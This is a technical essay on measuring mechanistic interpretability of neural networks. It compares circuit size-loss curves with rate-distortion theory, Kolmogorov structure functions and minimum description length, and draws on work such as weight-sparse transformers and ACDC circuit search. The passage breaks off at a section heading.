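# Measuring interpretability as a tradeoff between explanation length and behavioral fidelity

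## Circuits and the curve of size against loss

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations, not only from its inputs and outputs. A common method is to pick out a small part of the network, disable everything else, and check whether the part still produces the behavior of interest. The explanation is supposed to be better when the part is smaller and the behavior suffers less, so researchers plot size against loss. They first used these plots to compare search methods and have since begun using them to compare whole networks. It is not obvious that the plots have any basis beyond convention. Information theory is the natural place to look for one, because its curves of description length against error are well understood.

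### Nodes, edges and circuits

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers for each token, the residual stream. Every layer reads from this list and adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

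leaving out some normalization steps. The attention block, Attn, moves information between tokens. It consists of several heads, and each head computes a query, a key and a value at every position. Where the query at one position matches the key at an earlier one, the head carries the value across. The multi-layer perceptron, MLP, works on each position alone. It multiplies the residual stream by a weight matrix, puts each result through a nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix to get what it adds back. The numbers in the middle are its neurons. A last matrix turns the final residual stream into scores, called logits, and from these come the probabilities of every possible next token.

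Since all this is multiplication and addition along fixed routes, researchers can draw the network as a graph and choose how fine to make it. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked mostly with whole attention heads and MLP blocks, which gives GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model, about 32,000 edges. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, worked with single weights. Their nodes are individual neurons, attention channels (one entry of a query, key or value), and reads from and writes to the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight between two nodes. Under this definition, the simplest MLP circuit is a neuron that reads one channel and writes to one channel, which has 3 nodes and 2 edges.

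A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims carries out a particular behavior. In practice, a set of prompts defines the behavior, so a circuit for "closing quotation marks" is a circuit for closing them on those prompts.

### What happens to the rest of the network

Testing a circuit means disabling everything outside it. There is no neutral way to disable a unit, because the units downstream still take some number as input. Ablation replaces the unit's value with one that should no longer carry its information, and there are three common ways to choose the replacement. Suppose a neuron has the value 5.2 inside double-quoted strings, 4.8 inside single-quoted ones, and 5.0 on average. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which erases the distinction but also puts the network in a state it may never otherwise reach. Mean ablation sets it to 5.0. Resample ablation copies the value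 from a run on another prompt, so a double-quoted string might get the 4.8 of a single-quoted one.

Conmy and colleagues prefer resampling because, they argue, replacing activations with zeros or means takes the network too far from activations that actually occur. Gao and colleagues chose the mean because resampling can miss part of a circuit. Researchers usually resample from a partner prompt that differs only in the feature under study. In one of Gao's tasks, the model must tell whether a variable holds a set or a string. The variable's name changes from pair to pair but is the same within each pair, so resampling within a pair leaves the name intact everywhere, and the search misses the part of the circuit that copies it. In early experiments, this kind of resampling gave better scores but less satisfying circuits. Gao and colleagues also found that drawing the replacement from the whole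 training text was a much harder test to pass than mean ablation.

The choice of ablation changes how large a circuit must be to reach a given loss. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found that, in several published circuits, small, reasonable-looking variations in the ablation procedure often significantly changed faithfulness scores, which measure how well a circuit matches the full model.

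### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

Two measures of error turn up on the loss axis. The cross-entropy of predictions $q$ under a distribution $p$ is

$$H(p,q) = -\sum_x p(x)\log q(x).$$

When $p$ puts all its weight on the true next token $y$, this reduces to $-\log q(y)$. A model that gives the correct closing quote a probability of 0.86 has a loss of $-\ln 0.86 \approx 0.15$ nats, while even odds between two quotes would cost 0.69 nats. (The nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. Base-2 logarithms give bits, and a nat is about 1.44 bits.)

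The Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence compares one set of predictions, $p$, with another, $q$. It is the average gap between their log-probabilities, weighted by $p$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\,\bigl[\log p(x) - \log q(x)\bigr].$$

If the full model gives two completions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the circuit gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the divergence is $0.9\ln 1.5 + 0.1\ln 0.25 \approx 0.23$ nats. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions match exactly. Cross-entropy on the true labels does not measure agreement with the model, so a circuit that puts more probability on the right answer than the model does will have a lower loss even though it behaves differently.

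### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

The nodes need not be the network's own neurons, and often they are not, because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis, superposition, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions and so have to overlap them. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to undo the overlap. It takes an activation vector $h$, computes a much longer vector $z$ in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds $h$ from it. The standard training objective is

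$$\|h - \hat h\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1,$$

where $\hat h$ is the rebuilt vector and $\lambda$ sets how hard the training pushes entries of $z$ toward zero. Each entry of $z$ is a feature, with luck one that a person can name. In variants that fix the number of active features, common settings run from 32 to about 150 per token.

A transcoder applies the same method to a computation. It predicts an MLP block's output from its input, again through a few active features, so it can take the block's place. Researchers can then trace a circuit from feature to feature through the replacement network. The replacement is only approximate. Barez and colleagues report that when one group replaced all the MLP blocks of an 18-layer model with transcoders that write to several layers at once, the replacement network agreed with the original on the most likely next token for only about half of the prompts.

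### From single circuits to curves

Researchers found early circuits by hand, and each was a single point, with one size and one score. Automated search made curves possible. ACDC, the algorithm of Conmy and colleagues, starts with the whole graph and works from the output back toward the input. At each edge it resamples the value that passes along it, and it deletes the edge if the KL divergence from the full model rises by less than a threshold $\tau$. On a task where GPT-2 Small must complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, ACDC kept 68 of the 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. A larger $\tau$ deletes more edges, so running the search with many values of $\tau$ produces a scatter of circuits. To compare ACDC with two older pruning methods, Conmy and colleagues plot the circuits' KL divergence against their number of edges on induction, the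 task of continuing a sequence that has already occurred in the text. With zero ablation, all the best circuits above 20 edges came from ACDC, though its advantage was slight.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, wrote the problem down as an optimization. For a model with edge set $\mathcal G$, find the circuit $\mathcal C$ that solves

$$\min_{\mathcal C}\; \mathbb E\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\mathcal G}\,\|\,p_{\mathcal C})\right] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 1-\frac{|\mathcal C|}{|\mathcal G|}\ge c .$$

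Solving this problem at every sparsity level $c$ gives a curve of size against loss. Searching every subset of edges is infeasible, so the method gives each edge a mask value between 0 and 1 and trains the masks by gradient descent. On a task about who receives an object in a sentence with two names, its circuits were as faithful as those of the next-best method and had 2.65 times fewer edges.

### The experiment on weight-sparse transformers

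Gao and colleagues at OpenAI changed the network as well as the search. They trained small transformers on Python code and forced most of the weights to be exactly zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix, and they gradually reduced the number kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest networks, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A neuron in such a network can read from and write to only a few channels, which leaves little room to spread a concept over many of them. The hope is that the network's own neurons and channels will be meaningful, making SAEs unnecessary.

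To measure whether it worked, the group wrote 20 small tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. One task is to close a string with the correct quote mark, single or double. Another is to close a list with one bracket or two, as needed. A third is to follow a variable with `.add` if it is a set or `+=` if it is a string.

Making one point on the curve then goes as follows. Every node gets a mask that is either on or off, the same for all prompts and all positions in the text. An off node stays frozen at its mean over the pretraining data. A hidden parameter between −1 and 1 decides each mask's state, and gradient descent adjusts these parameters to minimize

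$$\text{task cross-entropy} + \kappa\cdot(\text{number of nodes kept}).$$

An on/off switch has no useful gradient, so training uses the slope of a smooth step instead. After training, a bisection search finds the number of nodes that just reaches a target loss, 0.15 by default. If this loss is in nats, the unit the paper uses for its other losses, it corresponds to a typical probability of 0.86 on the right answer. The procedure also fits a scale and a shift to the circuit's output logits, because pruned networks are often badly calibrated. Gao's group doubt whether this step is principled in general. It also gives each circuit two adjustable numbers that are not counted in its size.

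The size of a circuit is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, among its remaining nodes, and the average over the 20 tasks is a geometric mean. Circuits of 10, 100 and 1,000 edges would average 100 this way, compared with 370 for the ordinary mean. The geometric mean keeps one task with a very large circuit from dominating the average, and it makes the main comparison a ratio of sizes. Repeating the procedure for a range of target losses produces the curve of size against loss.

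Gao and colleagues' main comparison is between a sparse network and a dense one with the same pretraining loss, so the two predict Python code about equally well overall. They plotted circuit size, from 256 to 65,536 edges, against task loss, from 0.002 to 0.5, on logarithmic axes. At any given loss, the sparse network's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller. In the opposite test, ablating only the circuit and leaving the rest of the network intact severely damaged performance on the task.

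It is harder to say how much of the factor of 16 is due to the networks, because each point is the smallest circuit that the search found, which is only an upper limit on the smallest that exists. The learned masks found much smaller circuits than a simpler ranking of nodes by estimated importance. Even the learned masks gave poor results at first, and improved greatly over the 256 pruning runs that the group used to tune the settings for each pair of network and task. The search also minimizes the number of nodes, while the plot shows the number of edges. In a dense network nearly every weight between two kept nodes is nonzero, so ten residual channels feeding ten neurons make 100 edges whether or not the behavior needs them. In a sparse network the same twenty nodes might have a dozen edges. The group say that pruning edges directly would be ideal. Doing so might well shrink the dense circuits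 more than the sparse ones, though nobody can tell by how much from these data.

### The quote circuit

Besides being small, the circuit that closes strings has a mechanism that can be described step by step. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The first MLP block writes two signals into the residual stream. The first is positive after any opening quote, and the second is positive after a double quote and negative after a single one. Ten layers later, an attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. Its query is practically constant, so at the end of the string the head attends to the opening quote, copies its type, and raises the probability of the matching closing quote. The neurons and attention channels involved have 41 edges to the rest of the network in total, and the circuit uses 9 of them.

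A circuit for counting brackets allowed a harder test. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over the preceding text, and another applies a threshold to the average. If the network works this way, a stray open bracket in a comment should cause an error, and a very long list should dilute the average until the network no longer detects that the list is nested. Both errors occurred in the full, unpruned network, and long lists also caused errors in dense networks of similar ability. This is better evidence than a low loss on the task's own prompts, because the circuit led to correct predictions about prompts outside that set. Small circuits that reproduce a behavior can still misdescribe the network. The group understood only a few circuits this well. They picked ones that looked simple, spent about one researcher-day on each, and removed some leftover nodes by hand.

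Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times more computation to train and run than dense ones of comparable ability, partly because graphics processors are built for dense blocks of numbers. The researchers do not expect such networks to match frontier models. As a partial remedy, they trained sparse networks alongside existing dense ones, with learned maps between the two. When they altered the quote-type signal in the sparse network and mapped the change to the dense network, the dense network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. They call this result preliminary.

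### The second frontier

Another plot in the same paper is easy to confuse with the size-loss curve, but each of its points is an entire network. The horizontal axis shows pretraining loss, a proxy for capability, and the vertical axis shows average circuit size at the fixed task loss of 0.15, a proxy for interpretability. The networks have between 0.9 and 14.8 million nonzero weights. When the total number of weights (zeros included) is fixed, allowing fewer nonzero weights makes circuits smaller but pretraining loss worse. Widening the network while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed improves both. The group has not managed to sustain this improvement beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

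This frontier is built by reading the circuit size at one loss value from each network's size-loss curve and treating that size as a property of the network. Any doubt about comparing circuit sizes between networks therefore applies to the frontier too.

### Two uses of the curve

A size-loss curve needs little justification as a way to rank search methods on one network, because the network, graph, prompts and ablation stay the same and only the algorithm changes. If one method reaches a lower KL divergence at every number of edges, it is better at this optimization problem, and any order-preserving rescaling of either axis, such as plotting the square root of the divergence, would leave it better. The ranking can change with the setup, however. ACDC did badly on two tiny transformers with known circuits when it used resample ablation, but recovered the circuits perfectly when it used zero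 ablation.

When the curves cross, the ranking of methods can depend on how circuit size is scaled. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores each method by the area under its curve of faithfulness against circuit size, and by the area between that curve and the line where the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model. Both areas depend on how sizes are spaced along the axis and how they are counted. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) explains that the benchmark counts a node as equivalent to all its outgoing edges, and one of a node's $d$ neurons as $1/d$ of that. This convention is sensible, but a different one could reorder methods with similar scores.

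Using the curve to rank networks by interpretability requires much stronger assumptions. Because the networks have different graphs, an edge in one must count the same as an edge in the other. The search must come equally close to the true minimum in both. A smaller circuit must also be easier to understand, which Gao and colleagues accept only in part, calling circuit size a proxy. One of their side experiments shows how this proxy can be misleading. They forced every node in a circuit to take one of two values, reasoning that a feature that is simply on or off takes less explaining than one whose strength matters. The results were noisy, but networks with more nonzero weights tended to tolerate this better, even though they are less interpretable when measured by circuit size.

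The two axes of the curve have different units. The loss axis is in nats, whether it shows cross-entropy on the true labels or divergence from the model, and nats convert to bits by a constant. The size axis is a count of edges, and an edge doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of information, if only because it takes more bits to single one out in a larger network. Suppose one circuit has 400 edges and a loss of 0.15, and another has 200 edges and a loss of 0.20. The curve doesn't show which is the better explanation, because it doesn't specify how large a reduction in loss would justify an extra edge. To decide between them, we would need to measure size and loss in a common unit.

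## Rate-distortion theory and what it says about one trained network

Claude Shannon developed the rate-distortion curve, which plots bits against error, for lossy compression, which makes a file such as a photograph smaller by discarding part of it. The curve slopes down like a size-loss curve and marks the best tradeoff that any code can reach. Several groups have used the term "rate-distortion" for explanations of neural networks. Shannon's theory is about random sources, but a trained network is one fixed object, so whether his theorems apply depends on what these groups treat as random.

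### Shannon's curve

A source produces samples $X$ with known probabilities. A sender encodes sequences of samples as bits, and a receiver decodes the bits into reconstructions $\hat X$. A distortion function $d(x,\hat x)$ measures the error in each reconstruction, for example as the squared difference. The rate is the number of bits per sample. Sender and receiver agree on the code beforehand, and the rate doesn't include the bits needed to describe that code, which matters a great deal for circuits.

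The rate-distortion function is

$$R(D)=\min_{p(\hat x\mid x)\,:\;\mathbb E[d(X,\hat X)]\le D} I(X;\hat X).$$

The minimum is over all rules, deterministic or random, that turn samples into reconstructions with average distortion at most $D$. The mutual information $I(X;\hat X)$ is the average number of bits by which seeing $\hat X$ reduces uncertainty about $X$. A less accurate reconstruction can reveal less about the sample, so a larger $D$ allows a smaller $I(X;\hat X)$.

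Shannon's coding theorem connects this definition to actual codes. Vereshchagin and Vitányi state it as two bounds in *Rate Distortion and Denoising of Individual Data Using Kolmogorov complexity*. Let $r^n(D)$ be the number of bits the best code needs for a block of $n$ independent samples. Then $r^n(D)\ge nR(D)$ for every $n$, and for any $\epsilon>0$, $r^n(D+\epsilon)\le n(R(D)+\epsilon)$ once $n$ is large enough. So no code uses fewer than $R(D)$ bits per sample, even when $n=1$, but a code that comes close to $R(D)$ may need very long blocks.

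The standard example is a Gaussian source with variance $\sigma^2$ and squared error as the distortion. Write the mutual information as $h(X)-h(X\mid\hat X)$, where $h$ is the entropy of a continuous variable. The first term is $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi e\sigma^2)$. The error $X-\hat X$ has a mean square of at most $D$, and no variable with that mean square has more entropy than a Gaussian, so the second term is at most $\tfrac12\log_2(2\pi eD)$. Subtracting gives

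$$R(D)=\tfrac12\log_2\frac{\sigma^2}{D}\qquad\text{for } D\le\sigma^2 .$$

A reconstruction reaches this bound when it and its error are independent Gaussians with variances $\sigma^2-D$ and $D$. When $D$ is above $\sigma^2$, the rate is zero because the receiver can output the mean without being sent any bits. At the bound, one bit per sample cuts the error to a quarter of the variance, and two bits cut it to a sixteenth. Coding one sample at a time can't do this well. The best one-bit rule sends the sign, which leaves an error of $1-2/\pi\approx0.36$ of the variance.

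$R(D)$ is also convex, so it never rises above the line segment joining any two of its points. This is because a sender can time-share between two codes, using one for half of the samples and the other for the rest. Doing so averages their rates and distortions, and the best code at the average rate must do at least as well. With $\sigma^2=1$, alternating between no bits (error 1) and one bit (error 0.25) uses half a bit per sample and gives an error of 0.625, compared with the optimum of 0.5 at that rate.

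### Activations as the source

To apply rate-distortion theory to a circuit, we have to define the source, the codewords, the decoder and the distortion measure. The distortion measure is easy to choose, since KL divergence from the model's outputs works, but the source is harder to define.

Rate-distortion theory applies naturally to prompts because they come from a distribution. Each prompt produces a set of activations. The codeword is a compressed record of them, such as the list of active features in a sparse autoencoder, and the decoder rebuilds the activations so that the rest of the network can run on them. The rate is in bits per input, and Shannon's theorems hold, including the convexity of the rate-distortion function.

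The rate doesn't include the length of the circuit's description, because the circuit is part of the coding scheme that sender and receiver agreed on in advance. Suppose the task is to close a string with the right quote mark, single and double quotes are equally common, and distortion is the fraction of wrong marks. Then $R(D)=1-H(D)$, where $H(D)=-D\log_2D-(1-D)\log_2(1-D)$. Perfect performance takes 1 bit per string, and an error rate of 14% takes about 0.42 bits. These numbers depend only on the task, so they are the same for a dense network and a sparse one and don't reflect the sixteenfold gap in circuit size that Gao and colleagues measured between such networks.

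This analysis is still useful for other questions. Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026), in *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, treated human observers and 18 vision networks as noisy channels from images to 16 answer categories. From each system's table of confusions, they inferred that system's penalty for each confusion, then computed its rate-distortion curve numerically. Most families of networks had steeper and more sharply bent curves than humans, in some cases at similar accuracy, though vision transformers were close to humans in curvature. Because the inferred penalties differ between systems, the distortion axis means something different for each one. Two networks with identical confusion tables would get identical curves even if one had a thousand times as many weights.

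### A population of networks as the source

Each sample could instead be a whole network, such as one architecture trained from a new random seed. The codeword is then an explanation, the decoder turns it into a function, and the distortion is the average disagreement between that function and the network. The rate is in bits per network, the right unit for an axis that measures explanation size.

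The rate can be calculated exactly in a toy case where the source draws yes-or-no functions of $n$ bits, all equally likely. Each function is a table of $2^n$ fair coin flips, so the rate is $2^n(1-H(D))$ bits per function, where $D$ is the allowed fraction of wrong entries and $H$ is the binary entropy. With ten input bits, the table has 1,024 entries, and getting three quarters of them right takes about 193 bits.

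A counting argument shows that most individual functions need nearly this much. There are fewer than $2^{k+1}$ explanations of at most $k$ bits, and each lies within distortion $D\le\tfrac12$ of at most $2^{H(D)2^n}$ functions. Unless $k$ is close to $2^n(1-H(D))$, these explanations together cover only a tiny fraction of all functions. This lower bound on explanation length holds regardless of the explainer's skill.

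Trained networks aren't tables of coin flips, though, and $R(D)$ depends heavily on which population of networks one chooses as the source. Suppose a laboratory trains a million networks and uses them as the source. Then 20 bits are enough to identify any one of them to a receiver who has all million. This code has zero distortion but doesn't explain anything about the network. If the source is a single network, $R(D)$ is zero at every $D$.

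The coding theorem is also of limited use for explaining one network. Its achievability result relies on describing many networks jointly, which isn't possible when there is only one to explain. Its lower bound still holds when networks are described one at a time, but it bounds the average description length over the population, and a particular network may be much simpler than average.

### One network and no source

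Andrei Kolmogorov's approach to information does without a source. The Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it on some fixed universal computer. Vereshchagin and Vitányi use it to give each individual object $x$ its own rate-distortion function (they use a slightly different variant of $K$):

$$r_x(\delta)=\min_y\{K(y): d(x,y)\le\delta\}.$$

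Replacing $x$ with the network and $y$ with the explanation gives an idealized size-loss curve. For each level of distortion, the curve gives the length of the shortest program whose behavior stays within that distortion of the network's. The distortion is an average over prompts, so it still requires a distribution over prompts, but not one over networks.

This definition generalizes the structure function, which Kolmogorov proposed in 1974. Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, define it as

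$$h_x(\alpha)=\min_S\{\log_2|S| : x\in S,\ K(S)\le\alpha\}.$$

Here $x$ is a string of data, and a model of $x$ is any finite set $S$ that contains it. Describing the model takes up to $\alpha$ bits, and picking $x$ out of $S$ takes another $\log_2|S|$ bits. For a network, $x$ could be the list of its answers on every test prompt, and $S$ could be all the lists consistent with a circuit's predictions. If the circuit determines most of the answers, $S$ is small.

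The two costs together can't fall below $K(x)$ by more than a constant. A model is called sufficient if its two costs add up to $K(x)$, and the simplest sufficient model captures all the regularity in the data. Beyond that point, each extra bit of model saves only one bit of index, so the extra bits describe only noise.

De Rooij and Vitányi, in *Approximating Rate-Distortion Graphs of Individual Data*, tried this on a 64-by-64-pixel black-and-white image of a cross after flipping 377 pixels at random. Their compressor encoded the noisy image in 3,179 bits. The simplest sufficient description they found took 260 bits and differed from the clean cross in three pixels. If a network's curve had such a corner, it would be a principled place to stop adding edges. Finding it requires measuring both the explanation's length and its error in bits, as the minimum description length principle does.

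Without a source, the curve can have almost any shape. Vereshchagin and Vitányi proved that, within broad limits, every candidate curve approximately matches the curve of some string. In one of their examples, a string of $n$ bits takes about $0.73n$ bits to describe exactly and about $0.08n$ bits if a sixth of its bits may be wrong. The description gets almost no shorter until a third of the bits may be wrong, and then the curve falls to zero, so it isn't convex. Shannon's smoother function describes only the approximate average over many strings from a well-behaved source. Explanations of a particular network therefore need not show diminishing returns, and whether its curve has an elbow is an empirical question.

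Kolmogorov complexity has practical problems too. An algorithm can approach it from above by finding shorter and shorter programs, but no algorithm can approach it from below. Changing the universal computer also shifts all lengths by up to a constant, which is negligible for megabytes of weights but could easily exceed the length of a description of a circuit with nine edges.

The length of an explanation also depends on what the receiver already has. When De Rooij and Vitányi gave the program two chapters of an Oscar Wilde novel as side information, the compressed size of a passage from the same book fell from 3,344 to 1,746 bits. The receiver of a circuit normally has the entire network, since a list of edges means nothing without it. If researchers didn't require an explanation to list its parts, "run the network" would be a perfect explanation only a few bits long, and the curve would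 drop to zero distortion at that length.

### Choosing input features

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, applied the idea to a smaller problem. They fix one classifier $\Phi$ and one input $\mathbf x$, and ask which features of the input decide the output. Keep the features in a set $S$, fill in the others at random, and call the result $\mathbf y$. Then

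$$D(S)=\mathbb E\left[\tfrac12\bigl(\Phi(\mathbf x)-\Phi(\mathbf y)\bigr)^2\right],\qquad R(\epsilon)=\min\{|S| : D(S)\le\epsilon\}.$$

This $R$ is a number of features, although the notation suggests a rate. It is defined for one fixed input rather than a source, so it is closer to Kolmogorov's function than to Shannon's. Unlike in Kolmogorov's function, the only descriptions allowed are subsets of the input, and their length is the number of features they contain.

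A companion paper, *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), uses the function $\Phi=(x_1\wedge x_2)\vee\neg x_3$, which is small enough to work through by hand. At the input $(1,1,1)$ the answer is 1. Keeping $x_1$ and $x_2$ always preserves this answer when the remaining feature is filled in at random. Keeping only $x_1$ preserves it in 3/4 of the random fillings, and keeping nothing preserves it in 5/8. The corresponding distortions are 0, 1/8 and 3/16. Keeping only $x_3$ preserves the answer in just 1/4 of the fillings, which is worse than keeping nothing. Adding a part to an explanation can therefore make it less accurate, and a search that changes one part at a time can go in the wrong direction.

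The problem is extremely hard for large inputs. The companion paper proves that it is $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$-complete to decide whether some set of at most $k$ features preserves the answer with probability at least $\delta$, for any $\delta$ in $[1/2, 1)$. Proposed solutions to ordinary NP problems are easy to check, but here even checking is hard, because it requires finding what share of exponentially many fillings preserve the answer. PP is the class of such majority questions, and $\mathsf{NP}^{\mathsf{PP}}$ adds the search for a good set.

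Macdonald and colleagues prove that even approximating the smallest set is hard in the worst case. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor $d^{1-\alpha}$ of the smallest, where $d$ is the number of features and $\alpha$ is any number between 0 and 1. Keeping every feature already achieves a factor of $d$. The hard cases in the proof encode logic puzzles, so trained networks may well be easier. But circuit search with resample ablation is essentially this problem when there is one prompt and only input nodes can be cut, so an efficient exact method for circuits in general would be surprising.

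In practice, Macdonald and colleagues give each feature a relevance score between 0 and 1 and use gradient descent to minimize the distortion plus a penalty on total relevance. Gao and colleagues' pruning objective has the same form, with nodes in place of features.

Replacing bits with a count changes the theory, however. In *ZORRO*, a method for networks that classify the nodes of a graph, Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2021) start from Shannon's minimum of mutual information but then minimize the size of the selected set instead. The two measures can differ, because a feature that never varies adds one to the count but carries no information, and two identical features add two but carry the information of one. The same is true of edges in a circuit.

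### Why a measured curve is only an upper bound

The ideal curve may lie far below a published one, even when both use the same measure of length, partly because the search is heuristic. De Rooij and Vitányi had this problem even with tiny images. Greedy search quickly got stuck in solutions that were very bad overall, and exhaustive search was feasible only for objects that compress to about 25 bits, so they used a genetic algorithm that took days or weeks. Their lengths were also upper bounds. The compressor used 2,736 bits to encode the pattern of flipped pixels in the cross, while a simple code for choosing 377 pixels out of 4,096 needs about 1,810.

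Even a perfect search would leave another gap, because circuits are a narrow family of explanations. Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out that restricting the allowed descriptions can only raise the curve, sometimes by a lot. A circuit is a subgraph of the network, so it can drop a weight but can't round it, merge ten neurons into one, or replace a block of the network with a formula. If a network needs all of its thousands of weights to add two numbers, its smallest circuit has thousands of edges, even though a one-line program does the same thing.

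Interpolating between points isn't safe either. Suppose a search finds one circuit with 100 edges and a loss of 0.4, and another with 300 edges and a loss of 0.1. If these were codes for a stream of data, time-sharing, or using each code half the time, would average 200 edges and a loss of 0.25. But an explanation has to be stated in full, so using each circuit on half the prompts means describing both, plus a rule for choosing between them, which takes at least 300 edges. Flipping a coin to decide which circuit to publish would average 200 edges and a loss of 0.25, but neither circuit has those values.

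The search has established a step function, in which any target loss from 0.1 up to 0.4 requires 300 edges until someone finds a circuit in between. A bulge in the curve may also reflect how the best circuits themselves are arranged, so it doesn't prove that the search was bad.

### A general lower bound?

Upper bounds would be easier to interpret if there were a lower bound to set beside them. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, offers one. He defines the explanation complexity $\kappa_f(\delta)$ of a model $f$ as the smallest $k$ for which some function $g$ with $K(g)\le k$ has an error of at most $\delta$. This is the individual rate-distortion function again, with $f$ as the object. His theorem is

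$$\kappa_f(\delta)\ge R_f(\delta)-O(1),$$

where $R_f(\delta)$ is the minimum number of bits needed to represent $f$ with distortion at most $\delta$.

The proof has two steps. First, by the definition of $R_f$, any $g$ within the allowed distortion takes at least $R_f(\delta)$ bits. Second, $K(g)$ is within a constant of any other universal code length. But $\kappa_f(\delta)$ is the minimum number of bits needed to represent $f$ within $\delta$ in one particular universal code, so the theorem compares a quantity with itself and gives no way to calculate either side. If $R_f$ were Shannon's function instead, it would be zero, because a fixed $f$ is a source with only one outcome, and the inequality would hold trivially.

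Another of Rao's theorems mixes up two of the units distinguished above. It derives a minimum error by comparing $K(g)$, in bits per function, with the mutual information between the model's inputs and outputs, in bits per input. The function that copies a string of $n$ random bits is a counterexample. Its output carries $n$ bits about its input, but the same short program works for every $n$. For large $n$, the theorem implies that this program has a positive error as an explanation of the function, but its error is zero.

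His result on random functions is closer to the truth, but its length threshold is too high. He claims that for almost every yes-or-no function of $n$ bits, an explanation must be wrong on at least a quarter of the inputs unless its length is within about $n$ bits of the full table's $2^n$. But an explanation that stores 60% of the table and answers "no" everywhere else will be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, for an error of about 20%. The rate-distortion formula for this source gives an actual threshold of about $0.19\cdot2^n$ bits for a 25% error. The counting argument given earlier shows that the claim does hold below roughly that length.

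Rao also proves that, for sufficiently long explanations of a smooth function, each extra bit reduces the error by no more than the previous bit did. This holds only because an explanation as long as the shortest program for the model has no error left to reduce. The result doesn't constrain explanations shorter than the model, which are the only ones of interest.

### Bytes against KL divergence

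Work on file compression comes closest to measuring the individual curve. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (Koike-Akino, 2026) starts from the fact that many settings of the weights compute the same function. For example, the function stays the same if we reorder an MLP's hidden neurons along with their weights, or double one matrix and halve the next. In a small example from the paper, two matrices have six distinct values among their eight entries. Rescaling them makes every entry either 1 or 2 without changing their product, so the pair becomes easier to compress.

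Koike-Akino applied this to small language models. The rate is the size in bytes of the saved weights after compression with Zstandard, a standard compression program. The distortion is the mean KL divergence between the next-token predictions of the original and altered models. The search proposes a change to the weights, compresses the whole file, and keeps the change if the file shrinks and the divergence on a calibration text stays under a limit. Koike-Akino then measures the divergence again on text not used in the search.

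The search saved 14,416 bytes on SmolLM2-135M, a model with 135 million parameters, without changing the model's function. That is roughly 0.007% of its compressed file, which is about 208 million bytes. Allowing small changes in behavior, by rounding weights or setting small ones to zero, saved far more. On the 360-million-parameter version, the saving reached 131 million bytes, or 23.4%, at a KL divergence of 0.0089.

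At the far end of the curve, the reduction in file size is small relative to the damage to predictions. When Koike-Akino raised the search's limit on the divergence from 0.008 to 0.01, the larger model's file shrank by only another 0.06 percentage points, but the increase in its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) grew from 2.35% to 5.02% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The mean divergence on ordinary text barely reflects this kind of damage.

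These curves have a proper unit on each axis and describe one network, but they are still only upper bounds on the minimum size. When rounding could remove only one bit of precision, savings on the larger model stopped at 39.8 million bytes, however loose the limit on divergence. Allowing up to four bits raised the maximum to 131 million. At low divergence, though, the four-bit search sometimes did worse than the one-bit search, even though it could have made all the same choices, so the greedy search must have missed the true minimum. The saving at zero distortion also depends on the compressor. For the same file, it was 14,416 bytes with Zstandard but only 256 with ZipNN, which is designed for neural network weights.

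The smallest file for the larger model is still 429 million bytes. That file has to reproduce the model's predictions on ordinary text, whereas a circuit has to reproduce only one behavior, for a reader who already has the weights.

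## Minimum description length: pricing errors in bits

In 1978 the information theorist Jorma Rissanen proposed a way of choosing between hypotheses that measures size and error in the same unit. Imagine sending some data to a receiver in two parts, first a description of a hypothesis and then the data, encoded with the help of that hypothesis. The minimum description length (MDL) principle is to pick the hypothesis $H$ that makes the whole message shortest:

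$$\min_H\; L(H)+L(\text{data}\mid H).$$

In *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, Grünwald illustrates this two-part code with points scattered around a curve. A straight line takes few bits to state, but the sender must then state large errors. A polynomial of high enough degree passes through every point, but it has as many coefficients as there are points. The shortest message usually uses a polynomial of intermediate degree. For a neural network, the data are the model's outputs and the hypothesis is an explanation of the model, such as a circuit.

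### Probabilities as code lengths

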